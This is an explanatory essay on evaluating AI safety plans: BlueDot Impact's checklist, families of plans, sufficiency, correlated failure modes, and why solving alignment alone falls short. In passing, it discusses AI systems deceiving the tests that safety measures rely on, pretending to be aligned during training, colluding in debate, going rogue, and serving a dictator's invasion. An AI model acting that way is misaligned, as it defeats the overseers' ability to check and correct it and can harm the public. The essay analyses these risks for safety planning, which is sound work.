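# How to judge an AI safety plan: sufficiency, feasibility and coverage of misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control

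## What an AI safety plan is and where the criteria come from

An AI safety plan is a set of proposed actions, with people and institutions to carry them out, for making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and individual writers have published dozens of documents that they or their readers treat as such plans. Some propose a shared international laboratory, others a twenty-year worldwide halt, and at least one relies on threats to sabotage a rival's most dangerous project. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, has published a checklist for judging these plans. Its main tests are whether the actions would be enough if everyone carried them out, whether people plausibly would carry them out, and whether the actions reach every actor, country and period that matters.

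A few terms come up in nearly all of these documents. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In the narrow sense, it means getting the system to try to do what its operator intends, whether or not those intentions are good. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task. Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Planners like to use it to control AI development because chips are physical objects that a government can at least try to count. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot take it back after release.

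BlueDot considers three kinds of risk. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Authoritarian concentration of power is a person, small group or state using AI to gain or keep unchecked power. Loss of control is AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Some writers also worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without any AI seizing power.

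### Goals, forecasts, principles and company policies

Under BlueDot's definition, a plan must answer "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" includes both how the action helps with the larger aim and why the actor would want to take it. Most drafts leave out the second part.

"Solve alignment" fails this because it describes a condition the world should reach without saying who should do what to get there. Longer and more careful documents can also set out goals without saying who should do what. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at the AI company Anthropic, describes *The Checklist* (2024, unrelated to BlueDot's) as his best guess at the major goals that Anthropic or a similar developer will need to accomplish. His list would be useful to a planner, who would still need to write the assignments for everybody outside the company.

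A forecast has the opposite fault, since it describes events but gives no instructions. Suppose someone predicts that human-level AI will spread gradually, unemployment will climb to about 20%, and a basic income will keep society stable. BlueDot Impact uses almost exactly this scenario as a starting point in a guide to building plans. The planner has to work out which conditions made the good outcome possible and then who could bring them about.

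Principles are easier to spot, because nobody can carry out a value such as dignity by a set date. The same guide uses the European Union's list of fundamental rights (human dignity, liberty, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights, justice) as a template for noticing what AI might threaten. BlueDot warns that planners who start from broad categories of risk easily end up writing principles like these.

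A company's risk policy is harder to tell from a plan, because it names an actor and commits that actor to measures. People often call such policies safety plans, as the title of *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* illustrates. That review quotes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (replaced in February 2026), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. If a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, the company must put certain protections in place. But a plan could include a dozen such policies and still lack most of what it needs, because each policy binds only one company and doesn't cover what should happen when a competitor makes no such commitment or when a stranger modifies an open-weight model at home.

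### BlueDot's checklist

The required part of the checklist spells SAFE:

- Sufficient: if people carry out all the actions, the world ends up in a good state. BlueDot adds that solving alignment alone, or dealing with near-term risks alone, would not get there, and that a plan should "probably" cover misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control at a minimum.
- Action-orientated: the plan consists of actions that people can contribute to, as opposed to a list of things that happen.
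- Feasible: it is reasonably plausible that the actors will execute the plan. This generally rules out plans that need someone to act significantly against their own interests.
- Encompassing: the plan covers all the actions needed, and not only those for a short time frame or one jurisdiction.

A second, optional set of criteria spells CRISP. A clear plan is one that newcomers can understand quickly, which BlueDot takes to mean public, with a short summary at the top. A robust plan still works if some of its parts fail. An informed plan rests on evidence as well as theory, and ideally gives early signs of whether it is working. A specific plan has enough detail for people to see whether they have a role in it, and BlueDot concludes that some people now working in AI safety should find that they do not. A positive plan offers a future worth wanting, beyond survival. The post ends with a chatbot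 prompt that turns all nine criteria into questions about a draft plan. The question on incentives, which is blunter than the criterion itself, is whether any major actor has to work against its own incentives.

BlueDot Impact was using the four SAFE criteria before its public post, in working notes with entries from December 2024. The team had not yet written a plan, so it used the criteria to choose among methods for producing one, guessing how a plan from each method would score. It thought that working backwards from the careers that advisers already recommend to people entering the field would yield a plan rated high on action, feasibility and reach, but low on sufficiency. It expected that starting from broad categories of risk would give high sufficiency but only middling feasibility. These scores carry little weight because the plans did not exist, but they show why BlueDot wanted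 several tests, since a plan based on what people are already willing to do may not be sufficient.

By 5 January 2025, another page of notes from BlueDot Impact defined a plan as a description of proposed actions people could take to make AI go well. The notes added that the plan was not supposed to be a political agenda, though some political action might be inevitable. The public version dropped this disclaimer and added the question about who does what. It probably came out later in 2025, because BlueDot released it alongside the guide to building plans, which refers back to work done "in January". Adam Jones, then at BlueDot, very probably wrote it, since the guide gives the same first-person account of that January as a review of plans that appears among his posts.

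How to read the first criterion depends on what Jones means by "alignment". He has explained that he uses the word narrowly, to mean getting a system to try to do what its creators intend, because this makes the whole challenge easier to divide into subproblems. If "aligned" meant acting in humanity's best interests, it would be much less obvious that solving alignment leaves other problems to solve.

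BlueDot lists the three risks under "sufficient" and the reach over actors and time under "encompassing". The chatbot prompt defines "encompassing" as covering actors globally, from now until a safe state, including those who refuse to take part or actively oppose the plan. So a plan might deal with bioweapons, coups and runaway AI systems and still fail on reach, because it assigns every action to American companies before 2030. The two criteria overlap, since a set of actions that leaves out something necessary would not produce a good world either, but in practice they lead a reader to look for different gaps.

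### Jones's families of plans

Jones's review, *Key paths, plans and strategies to AI safety success* (BlueDot Impact, 2025), sorts the plans he found into seven families by the route each takes. He spent over 100 hours on the project in January, read more than 50 documents, interviewed more than ten researchers, and updated the list in June.

In some plans, an international coalition of states builds advanced AI first, does so safely, and uses it to move the rest of the world into a good state. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and one proposal has an EU core with Britain, Switzerland and Canada in an outer tier. In others, states agree that nobody should build dangerous AI and enforce the agreement, usually by controlling compute. The model for these plans is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti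 and colleagues, would halt the development of superintelligence everywhere for 20 years under a commission, a joint research unit and a tribunal. Milder versions would, for example, keep models capable of designing bioweapons away from states with poor cybersecurity.

Jones finds that some plans rely on threats where cooperation looks hopeless. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another's most destabilising AI projects by credibly threatening sabotage. The steps escalate from intelligence gathering to physical strikes.

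In other plans, a careful company or government project wins the race and uses its lead responsibly. Often the project first aligns an AI of roughly human ability and has it work out how to align superintelligence. Bowman's list of goals and a plan of Jones's own are of this kind. Societal resilience plans make little attempt to decide who builds what, and focus on defences, institutions and infrastructure that can withstand the shock. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, argues for a version in which defensive technologies outpace offensive ones.

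Another family is muddling through, which means taking many partial measures at once without committing to a single route. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* describes parallel work on alignment research, standards, careful development and information security. The last family is any combination of the others, an option Jones says people often forget. He thinks some pairs help each other. Deterrence could stop most threats and leave a resilient society to withstand the few that remain, and a credible threat of sabotage makes a treaty more attractive to sign.

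Jones's list maps the options well but uses the word "plans" loosely, and Jones himself put it in quotation marks. The entries include a catalogue of tools for regulators, a government institute's research agenda and a set of case studies on arms agreements. The forum post *What Success Looks Like* appears in four of the seven families because it sketches a different scenario for each. Few of the entries would pass the "action-orientated" test, and BlueDot itself complains that most AI safety plans are really lists of goals or vague principles.

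Planners end up in the muddling-through family without choosing it. BlueDot's team tried to build a plan from the bottom up by breaking each risk into scenarios, each scenario into steps, and each step into points where someone could intervene. About five major risks became roughly 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Many of the interventions conflicted (restricting open-weight models and spreading access to AI, for instance), and the result tended to resemble muddling through. Every intervention on such a list may be worth doing, but the list gives little guidance on which to do first.

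### Older tests from the military and from business

Professional planners worked on how to judge a plan long before AI safety existed. The US armed forces plan joint operations under Joint Publication 5-0, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for joint planning. Staff screen each possible course of action with five tests. An adequate course accomplishes the mission. A feasible one fits the available time, space and resources. An acceptable one is worth its cost and risk. A distinguishable one differs enough from the alternatives to give the commander a real choice. A complete one covers who, what, when, where, how and why.

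"Adequate" is close to BlueDot's "sufficient", and "complete" is close to its definition of a plan. BlueDot's "feasible" is broader than the military term. A commander can order a subordinate unit to move, so the military test is mostly about means. Nobody commands the world's AI developers and governments, so BlueDot has to consider motives as well. "Acceptable" has no counterpart on BlueDot's list. A campaign of strikes on data centres might be sufficient, and even feasible, but a reader could still reject it because of the losses it would cause or the war it might start. One can stretch the phrase "a good state" to cover that objection, but the military test covers it directly, which seems better. The Joint Chiefs also caution that doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgment remains paramount, a caveat that suits any checklist.

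BlueDot did look to business. Its January 2025 notes have a heading for *Good Strategy Bad Strategy*, a book by the management scholar Richard Rumelt. *The perils of bad strategy*, his article in McKinsey Quarterly, sets out the same ideas. Rumelt lists mistaking goals for strategy as one of the hallmarks of bad strategy. His example is a chief executive whose "20/20 plan" was for revenue to grow 20% a year with a profit margin of at least 20%. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen to achieve that, the chief executive answered that it took the will to win. An AI safety plan that says only "solve alignment" makes the same mistake. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" altogether because people hear it as a set of goals, but Rumelt's idea of a good strategy is very close to what BlueDot means by a plan.

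Rumelt says a good strategy has three parts: a diagnosis of the challenge, a guiding policy for dealing with it, and coherent actions that support the policy. He uses the chip company Nvidia in the 1990s as an example. The diagnosis was that Nvidia was losing the performance race in graphics chips. The policy was to release a new chip every six months, when the industry norm was eighteen. To do this, Nvidia set up three development teams on overlapping schedules, invested heavily in simulation, and took control of its driver software.

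SAFE has no criterion for whether a plan correctly identifies the main obstacle to safety, which matters when comparing Jones's families of plans. People who propose sabotage think the main obstacle is rivalry between states, while those who want a careful company to win tend to think it is an unsolved technical problem. Each side can write a plan that looks sufficient if its own diagnosis is right, so a reader using only the checklist would have to work out which diagnosis is correct.

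Rumelt and BlueDot also differ somewhat on breadth. Rumelt wants energy concentrated on one or a very few objectives, and he mocks a small city whose planning committee produced 47 strategies and 178 action items, number 122 of which was to create a strategic plan. BlueDot wants a plan to be "encompassing", which pushes planners towards including every action for every actor. A plan can meet both demands if a few central actions make the rest easier or unnecessary, as advocates of compute controls hope theirs would. Otherwise, a planner who takes "encompassing" literally may well produce a list as long and unfocused as the city's.

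## What it means for a plan to be sufficient

To test whether a plan is sufficient, we assume that all its actions are carried out and consider only what would follow. The feasibility test covers whether people will carry them out. A plan in which every company and government permanently stops building advanced AI next month could be sufficient, even though almost nobody expects that to happen.

A planner can exploit this by writing the good outcome into the action. "The leading company builds a superintelligence that reliably does what humanity wants" is sufficient almost by definition, so calling it sufficient is uninformative. Planners should instead describe actions that people can decide to take, without assuming those actions succeed. For example, a board could vote for "The leading company spends a fifth of its compute on alignment research for three years", which leaves open whether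 the research would succeed. Many plans would look much less sufficient if rewritten this way.

### Sufficient, necessary and certain

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. A scientific barrier might stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Any one of these is enough for survival, so none of them is necessary. Solving alignment is unnecessary if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If somebody does, alignment may be necessary but not enough, since people can use an obedient system for terrible ends.

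Survival is also a lower standard than BlueDot's "good state". Cappelen and colleagues would count a world as surviving if AI systems held political control over humanity but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, an outcome few planners would be content with.

Read literally, BlueDot's wording requires a guarantee that the world will be in a good state, which no plan can offer. As Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, no safety technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because people write the safety code and physical devices break. The sensible reading is that a good outcome must be very probable given the plan's actions. Cappelen and colleagues describe nearly the same quantity in a footnote, where they suggest that the probability of doom given a safety strategy may matter more for choosing one than the overall probability,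 which already includes guesses about what people will choose.

### The assumptions behind a verdict

How likely a plan's actions are to lead to a good outcome depends on facts that nobody knows yet. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard and that people can't change, such as which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would cope with. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the average of the chances under each possible problem profile, weighted by how probable each profile is.

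Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has a 95% chance of success if alignment is easy, 60% if it is moderately hard and 5% if it is very hard. A reader who gives those three cases probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% should give the plan a 79% chance of success. A reader who gives them 20%, 30% and 50% should give it about 40%. The two readers could disagree about whether the plan is sufficient even though they agree on how likely it is to succeed in each case.

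Timelines matter in the same way. The forum post *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* compares three strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. In cooperative development, several developers and governments work to get defensive technology in place before dangerous uses spread. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies effectively nationalises its AI companies and races to a dominant position. The third strategy is a global moratorium on the most powerful systems. The post assumes that all three are feasible in principle, so it comes close to comparing sufficiency alone.

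Cooperative development is the best strategy when alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is more than twenty years away, but it isn't viable on very short timelines because the incentives to race are too strong. Strategic advantage becomes a better option as timelines shorten and alignment gets moderately hard. If alignment is very hard, only the moratorium is viable, unless there is plenty of time. These rankings are judgements unsupported by data. Even so, one strategy is unlikely to be best in every case, and a planner who recommends one without giving a view on timelines and difficulty has made an incomplete argument.

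Planners most easily forget to state their assumptions about how outsiders will behave. Even if we assume that the plan's own actions are carried out, we can't assume that everyone else will react conveniently. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios and governance, gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who proposed shortly after Hiroshima that the United States use its monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm. He thought that if one or two wars proved necessary, they would be brief. Albert Einstein rejected the idea of a preventive war and pointed out that no military leader thought the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, with heavy losses. Whether Russell's plan was sufficient, with losses anyone would accept, depended almost entirely on what the Soviet Union would do.

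A usable verdict therefore includes its assumptions. For example, a plan might be "sufficient if powerful AI is at least eight years away, alignment yields to techniques that researchers are already testing, and no major state defects." Planners don't need to cover every conceivable case. Carlsmith warns that someone who insists on safety even if a breakthrough lets everyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence may end up advocating a highly coercive world government. But he also complains that many approaches seem to amount to "and if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". Convergence Analysis proposes that planners write a set of conditionals, with a different strategy and end state for each scenario, which takes more work but makes the assumptions hard to hide.

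### Three readings of "a good state"

BlueDot doesn't define "a good state." The phrase could mean that no catastrophe happens for now, that the danger has permanently passed, or that people live well.

The idea of lasting security comes from the literature on existential risk. *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020) sets out Toby Ord's definitions. Ord uses the term existential risk for anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which nobody could recover. Existential security is a place where such risk "is low and stays low". Convergence Analysis applies this to AI and calls the result an "endgame", a state in which AI poses almost no existential risk, permanently or at least for as long as people need to plan their future carefully. Chris Leong introduced the term "endgame" to the discussion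 of Carlsmith's essay in a comment, which noted that one strategy's endgame may be an intermediate step in another.

The risk has to stay low because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of getting through a century, a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years, and practically no chance of getting through ten thousand. Aird explains that lasting security doesn't require zero risk, but the yearly risk must either be extremely low or keep falling. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all time would be under 2%.

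Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A constant 0.1% risk of failure each year meets that standard, because the expected time to failure is a thousand years. But humanity would still be more likely than not to fail within that time, so the standard makes sense only if people use the time to reduce the risk further.

A flourishing world is more than this. Convergence Analysis says that an endgame doesn't describe human flourishing and only keeps it possible. Ord's strategy, as quoted in *What is existential security*, is to reach security first, then reflect for a long period on what to aim for, and only then achieve humanity's potential. BlueDot probably has lasting security in mind too. It lists an inspiring vision among its optional criteria, so its required test is unlikely to demand one. In its working notes, BlueDot also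 summarises the Convergence Analysis post under a heading that gives existential security as the goal, and says the idea is similar to what it wants from a strategy.

The verdict on a plan can reverse depending on which reading of "sufficient" the planner uses. Two years of perfect cyber defence, for example, would prevent one kind of catastrophe for now, but only someone who had no other danger in mind and was not concerned with what happened afterwards could call it sufficient. Carlsmith would call it a waystation, a milestone that makes later progress easier. His examples include a global pause and AI systems that can safely do alignment research, and he insists that whoever reaches a waystation still has to work out what to do next. Two years without AI-assisted break-ins could be very valuable as part of a plan that makes use of the time.

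A permanent moratorium on AI above some level of capability does much better. While it holds, nobody builds the AI that the planner fears, so if it holds forever, it gives lasting security from that AI. But calling the moratorium permanent assumes that it will succeed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban meant to protect humanity for thousands of years has to be an equilibrium, even though each party would like the benefits of advanced AI for itself. They consider a ban on anything beyond fairly powerful systems, which would have a fuzzy boundary, and then more radical bans on all machine learning or even on programming languages. Enforcement would also get harder over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Convergence Analysis, wants the ceiling on training compute to keep falling because algorithms keep getting more efficient.

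A moratorium also falls short of flourishing if superintelligence would bring large benefits. Carlsmith calls this outcome "costly non-failure", in contrast to "victory", in which people keep control and also get the main benefits. Convergence Analysis thinks a moratorium keeps humanity's options open, partly because humanity could lift it later, but that reason doesn't apply to a moratorium that nobody could ever lift. Such a moratorium might even count as an existential catastrophe, depending on the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Greaves, discusses definitions based on the loss of expected value and others based on the loss of potential. A permanent moratorium might meet a lost-potential definition if superintelligence were the only route to most of what humanity could achieve.

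A benevolent dictatorship could keep the peace for now, but its security would last only as long as its rulers stayed benevolent. If each new ruler had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of being as good as the last, the chance of ten good successions in a row would be about 35%. A planner could try to avoid this problem by handing enforcement to a well-controlled AI system that never dies, which Convergence Analysis calls an "AI Leviathan", but people might never be able to correct mistakes they made in building it. The dictator's subjects might be healthy and rich, but they would have no way to remove their ruler. Whether their world is flourishing depends on how much a reader values self-government, which can't be settled by estimating risk.

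### The case for breadth-first plans

In many plans, each step depends on the ones before it. Some writers call such plans "depth-first". For example, if a company plans to have a roughly human-level AI work out how to align superintelligence, a failure at any step ruins all the later ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a plan has eight conditions, each 90% likely to hold given the ones before it. The chance that all eight hold is only 43%.

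A "breadth-first" plan adds measures that work under different assumptions. If action X needs only condition A, Y needs only B, and Z needs only C, catastrophe requires all three conditions to fail. This differs from muddling through because the planner picks each measure to cover for a particular failure elsewhere. A list of forty partial measures may have no breadth if they all depend on AI systems behaving the same way in tests as in use.

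Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* sorts the hopeful scenarios into three kinds: AI progress hits a severe technical obstacle, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or humanity stops the race with an effective moratorium. A planner can act on only some of these, because nobody can arrange for a technical obstacle to exist. Convergence Analysis excludes "getting lucky" from its strategies for that reason.

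AI companies already build a little breadth into their plans. Google DeepMind's safety approach of April 2025 has two lines of defence against misalignment. Training aims to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and controls limit the harm if it does. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model. This approach is meant to work even if nobody has solved alignment. Both proposals still need a careful developer, so each counts as a single branch in a plan for the whole world.

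*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, is much broader. It covers a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, a US national project, light-touch regulation and a standoff based on threats of sabotage. It also includes questions about how to move away from the national project or light-touch regulation if either goes badly.

The branches can interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids harm and may barely change the odds of a ban. But a planner who relies on both accident prevention and a ban prompted by accidents can't count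 them as two full layers of protection.

### Redundant measures and common causes

The benefit of breadth is easy to overestimate. Suppose a plan has three measures, any one of which would prevent catastrophe, and each fails 30% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the failures are independent, all three measures fail together 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now add a 10% chance of a common cause that defeats all three, such as AI systems learning to deceive the tests on which every measure relies. In the other 90% of cases the measures fail independently as before, so the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027, or about 12.4%. That is more than four times as high. (Each measure now fails 37% of the time overall. Keeping that figure at 30% would give a total of about 11%, which is not much better.)

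Adding more measures of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth would lower the total chance of failure to 10.7%, and halving the independent failure rate of each of the original three would lower it to 10.3%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 7.6%, so a planner with these numbers should spend the next month looking for what could make all the measures fail together.

Dung and Mai make the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, including sudden jumps in capability and AI systems that pretend to be aligned from early in training. Three of the techniques take few resources to use today: training on human feedback, training on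 AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share almost all their weaknesses, and they all depend on the same basic way of building models.

Debate and representation engineering combine better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't affect it, but it might fail on a system that became deceptive early. Together they cover nearly everything on the list, except the danger that a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests more on argument than experiment, so individual entries may well be wrong. The method would also work for whole plans if the technical conditions were replaced with ones such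 as a war or unexpectedly short timelines.

Cappelen and colleagues handle dependence between their four layers by estimating each layer's chance of holding assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance, humanity's chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The method is correct in principle but hard to apply honestly. Someone who thinks oversight would probably work should be less confident in it if alignment has failed, because alignment is more likely to fail in worlds where AI systems are hard to understand, and oversight is harder there too.

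### If no plan can pass

Nobody can show that a plan is sufficient, because the outcome depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and on events over centuries, and nobody can run a trial. A critic can reasonably say that every plan therefore fails the test of sufficiency, so the test is useless for choosing between them.

One reply is to set a threshold of acceptable risk, as other dangerous industries do, and to call a plan sufficient if the chance of catastrophe falls below it. Some plans could then pass, though it remains possible that none would. But somebody has to choose the threshold on behalf of everyone who would bear the risk, and say what period it covers, since a figure that sounds strict for one year can be hopeless over a thousand. Somebody also has to estimate the risk. The estimates of the optimist and the pessimist above differ by a factor of more than 6,000, so a plan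 could pass or fail a 5% threshold depending on whose estimate was used. Even putting the risk no higher than 5% takes a lot of confidence. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that a person who gives an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will keep extremely powerful AI from ever arriving would still need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if it does arrive.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough. These arguments can use comparisons with other systems and appeals to guidelines, as well as direct estimates of risk. Early safety cases were likely to rest on showing that a system lacks the ability to do great harm, an argument that no longer works once systems have that ability. A whole plan has to cover the period after that, when risk thresholds matter most and the evidence for meeting them is weakest.

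The other reply is to compare plans and choose the least bad. This requires much less knowledge, because two people who disagree about the overall danger may still agree that one plan is safer than another, and uncertainties that affect both plans equally don't change the ranking. Different assumptions about timelines and alignment difficulty can still change it, so readers have to compare the plans under the same assumptions. A more serious problem is that a reader who only compares plans would choose one with a 60% chance of catastrophe over one with a 70% chance, and has no standard for rejecting both and concluding that people should keep looking.

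Comparing plans with each other is probably more useful than holding them to a threshold for people deciding what to work on, since the world will follow some course whether or not it meets anyone's threshold. But comparison is a poor guide to whether to build a superintelligence, which may be irreversible. Unless waiting is one of the options, choosing the least bad one could justify going ahead at almost any level of risk.

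## Why solving alignment would not be enough

A plan that only solves alignment fails BlueDot's first criterion. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as "solving alignment", and writers use the phrase to mean quite different things.

### What "solving alignment" could mean

In the most modest sense, solving alignment means knowing how to make an AI try to do what its operator intends. This is the narrow sense of alignment that Jones uses, often called intent alignment, and Bowman means much the same thing in *The Checklist*. Such a solution is engineering knowledge, and even if someone published it, no AI system would be safer until developers applied it.

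More ambitiously, alignment can mean giving AI good values, so that it treats people well even when its operator would prefer otherwise. In the most demanding version, which Carlsmith calls "complete alignment", a superintelligence fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

Carlsmith doesn't think people need complete alignment. His own definition, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), has four conditions:

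- Safety: people avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: some people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- Creation: somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people become able to draw on those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

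The definition leaves open whether the agents behave well because of their motives or because they have no opportunity to behave badly. Its "access" condition is also weaker than it seems, since it requires only that some people could use superintelligence to cure cancer, for example. Carlsmith counts the condition as met even if a totalitarian regime has the access and uses it mainly for bad ends.

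Solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense may also fail to prevent a later loss of control, the danger that alignment researchers worry about most. He says it is "very much not enough" to prevent this, even in the near term. For example, one company might solve alignment when another company's rogue AI is already loose, or it might have too little power to influence what its rivals do.

### Three premises

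Jones argued that other dangers would remain too, in *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), a short essay from January of that year. He assumes that AI able to do most remote jobs may arrive within a few years. People usually sort the risks of such AI into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment, and he thinks this hides large problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment perfectly. His case, with a little tidying, has three premises:

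1. Knowing how to align AI does not make every developer do it.
2. An AI that follows its operator will also follow a malicious or power-seeking operator.
3. Many obedient AIs in competition with one another can leave most people without influence, even if no operator is malicious.

A world in which somebody has solved alignment can therefore still go badly. Any one of the three premises is enough to support that conclusion, so a critic has to answer all of them. But the premises show only that bad outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

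### Developers who know the method and don't use it

Building an aligned AI system takes more time and money than building an unaligned one, and people in the field call the difference the alignment tax. A developer who does the extra work may fall behind one who doesn't. Jones thinks the advantages of being first are large enough to push even responsible companies into releasing systems early. He thinks national rules wouldn't solve this, because companies in several countries build frontier models. He expects any global agreement to be slow and hard to enforce.

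Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He is fairly optimistic that better training and tools for looking inside models can keep AI systems from acting against human wishes, but he worries most about the least responsible developers. Some AI companies, he writes, have been disturbingly negligent about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt that they will handle harder problems well. He concludes that only legislation can fix this. He could still be right about his competitors even though such laws might also suit Anthropic, which says it already does much of what they would require.

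Self-interest ought to encourage developers to use alignment methods. A commenter on Jones's essay argued that a company with a working method would surely use it, since failing to use it would be as deadly as not having it. Carlsmith agrees that nearly every actor has some reason to avoid losing control of AI, and he suggests that better information and shared techniques could make reckless developers more careful.

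But this only works on developers who believe the danger is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks skipping its last six months of safety work would add a 2% chance of catastrophe, while doing it would mean a 40% chance of losing the lead to a rival it distrusts. It might well skip the work. If ten companies each accept that 2% risk and their failures are independent, everyone faces about an 18% chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

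A critic could also avoid the first premise by defining "solving alignment" as aligning every powerful AI. Under that definition, solving alignment includes getting rival companies and governments to align their AIs, which researchers can't do in a laboratory.

### Good values and who chooses them

The second premise follows from what an alignment method is. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* notes that any method that can point an AI at the flourishing of all sapient life can also point it at anything else, so someone has to choose the goal.

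Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who hands his army to an AI general, which then invades a neighbouring country. If the dictator intended this, the AI hasn't gone rogue, and alignment has worked. Alignment would have failed if the general had refused to hand the army back. Amodei likewise starts his discussion of terrorism by supposing that AI does what people want and that anyone can rent it.

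An AI with good values would refuse such orders, and companies try to build AI that does. Amodei describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles meant to give the model the character of an ethical person. He thought it feasible to train Claude in 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of the document. Such a model should refuse to help a terrorist, and perhaps also a general planning a coup.

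But Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. A model's refusals restrain its users much more than they restrain the people who control its training. A commenter on Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) pointed out that people can easily make an open-weight model with good values merely obedient, with little loss of ability.

Herd expects the people who run the leading projects to choose obedience in any case. They probably prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. They would also have a respectable excuse, because obedience looks easier to achieve than good values and makes mistakes easier to correct. Another commenter replied that the owner of an AI that really followed instructions could tell it to "do the right thing". That may be true, but the owner would have to want to, and the AI would also follow an order to make its owner an emperor.

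Building an AI that nobody can redirect would stop a bad owner from misusing it, but it would also stop anyone from fixing a mistake in its values. Carlsmith is unwilling to give up the ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. A planner who wants an AI to refuse bad orders and still accept correction has to say who may correct it and who checks those people, which alignment research can't settle on its own.

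The objection succeeds against one version of the second premise. If every powerful AI had good values, and nobody could remove those values, a would-be tyrant would get no help from AI. But reaching that world would take much more than a technical method, because people would first have to agree on the values. Jones lists the question of whose ethics to use among the problems his essay doesn't try to cover.

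### Obedient AIs in competition

Suppose every developer uses the method and no operator means any harm. Companies could still replace their staff with AI systems that are cheaper and better and that do what their owners want. Jones fears that people would lose their bargaining power once nobody needed their work. He compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that live off natural resources to develop poor institutions and high inequality. His colleague Luke Drago calls the AI version the "intelligence curse". A government that gets its money from AI has little reason to keep paying a basic income to people who give it nothing in return. Even if the United States did pay its own citizens, Jones doubts that it would agree to share huge amounts of wealth with Russia and China.

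Jones takes seriously the objection that people adapted to earlier technologies. He answers that AI might also take whatever new jobs appear, and that the change might take about three years, compared with roughly 60 for the industrial revolution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If progress is slower than both men expect, the third premise is weaker, because people would have longer to secure their position while employers and governments still needed them.

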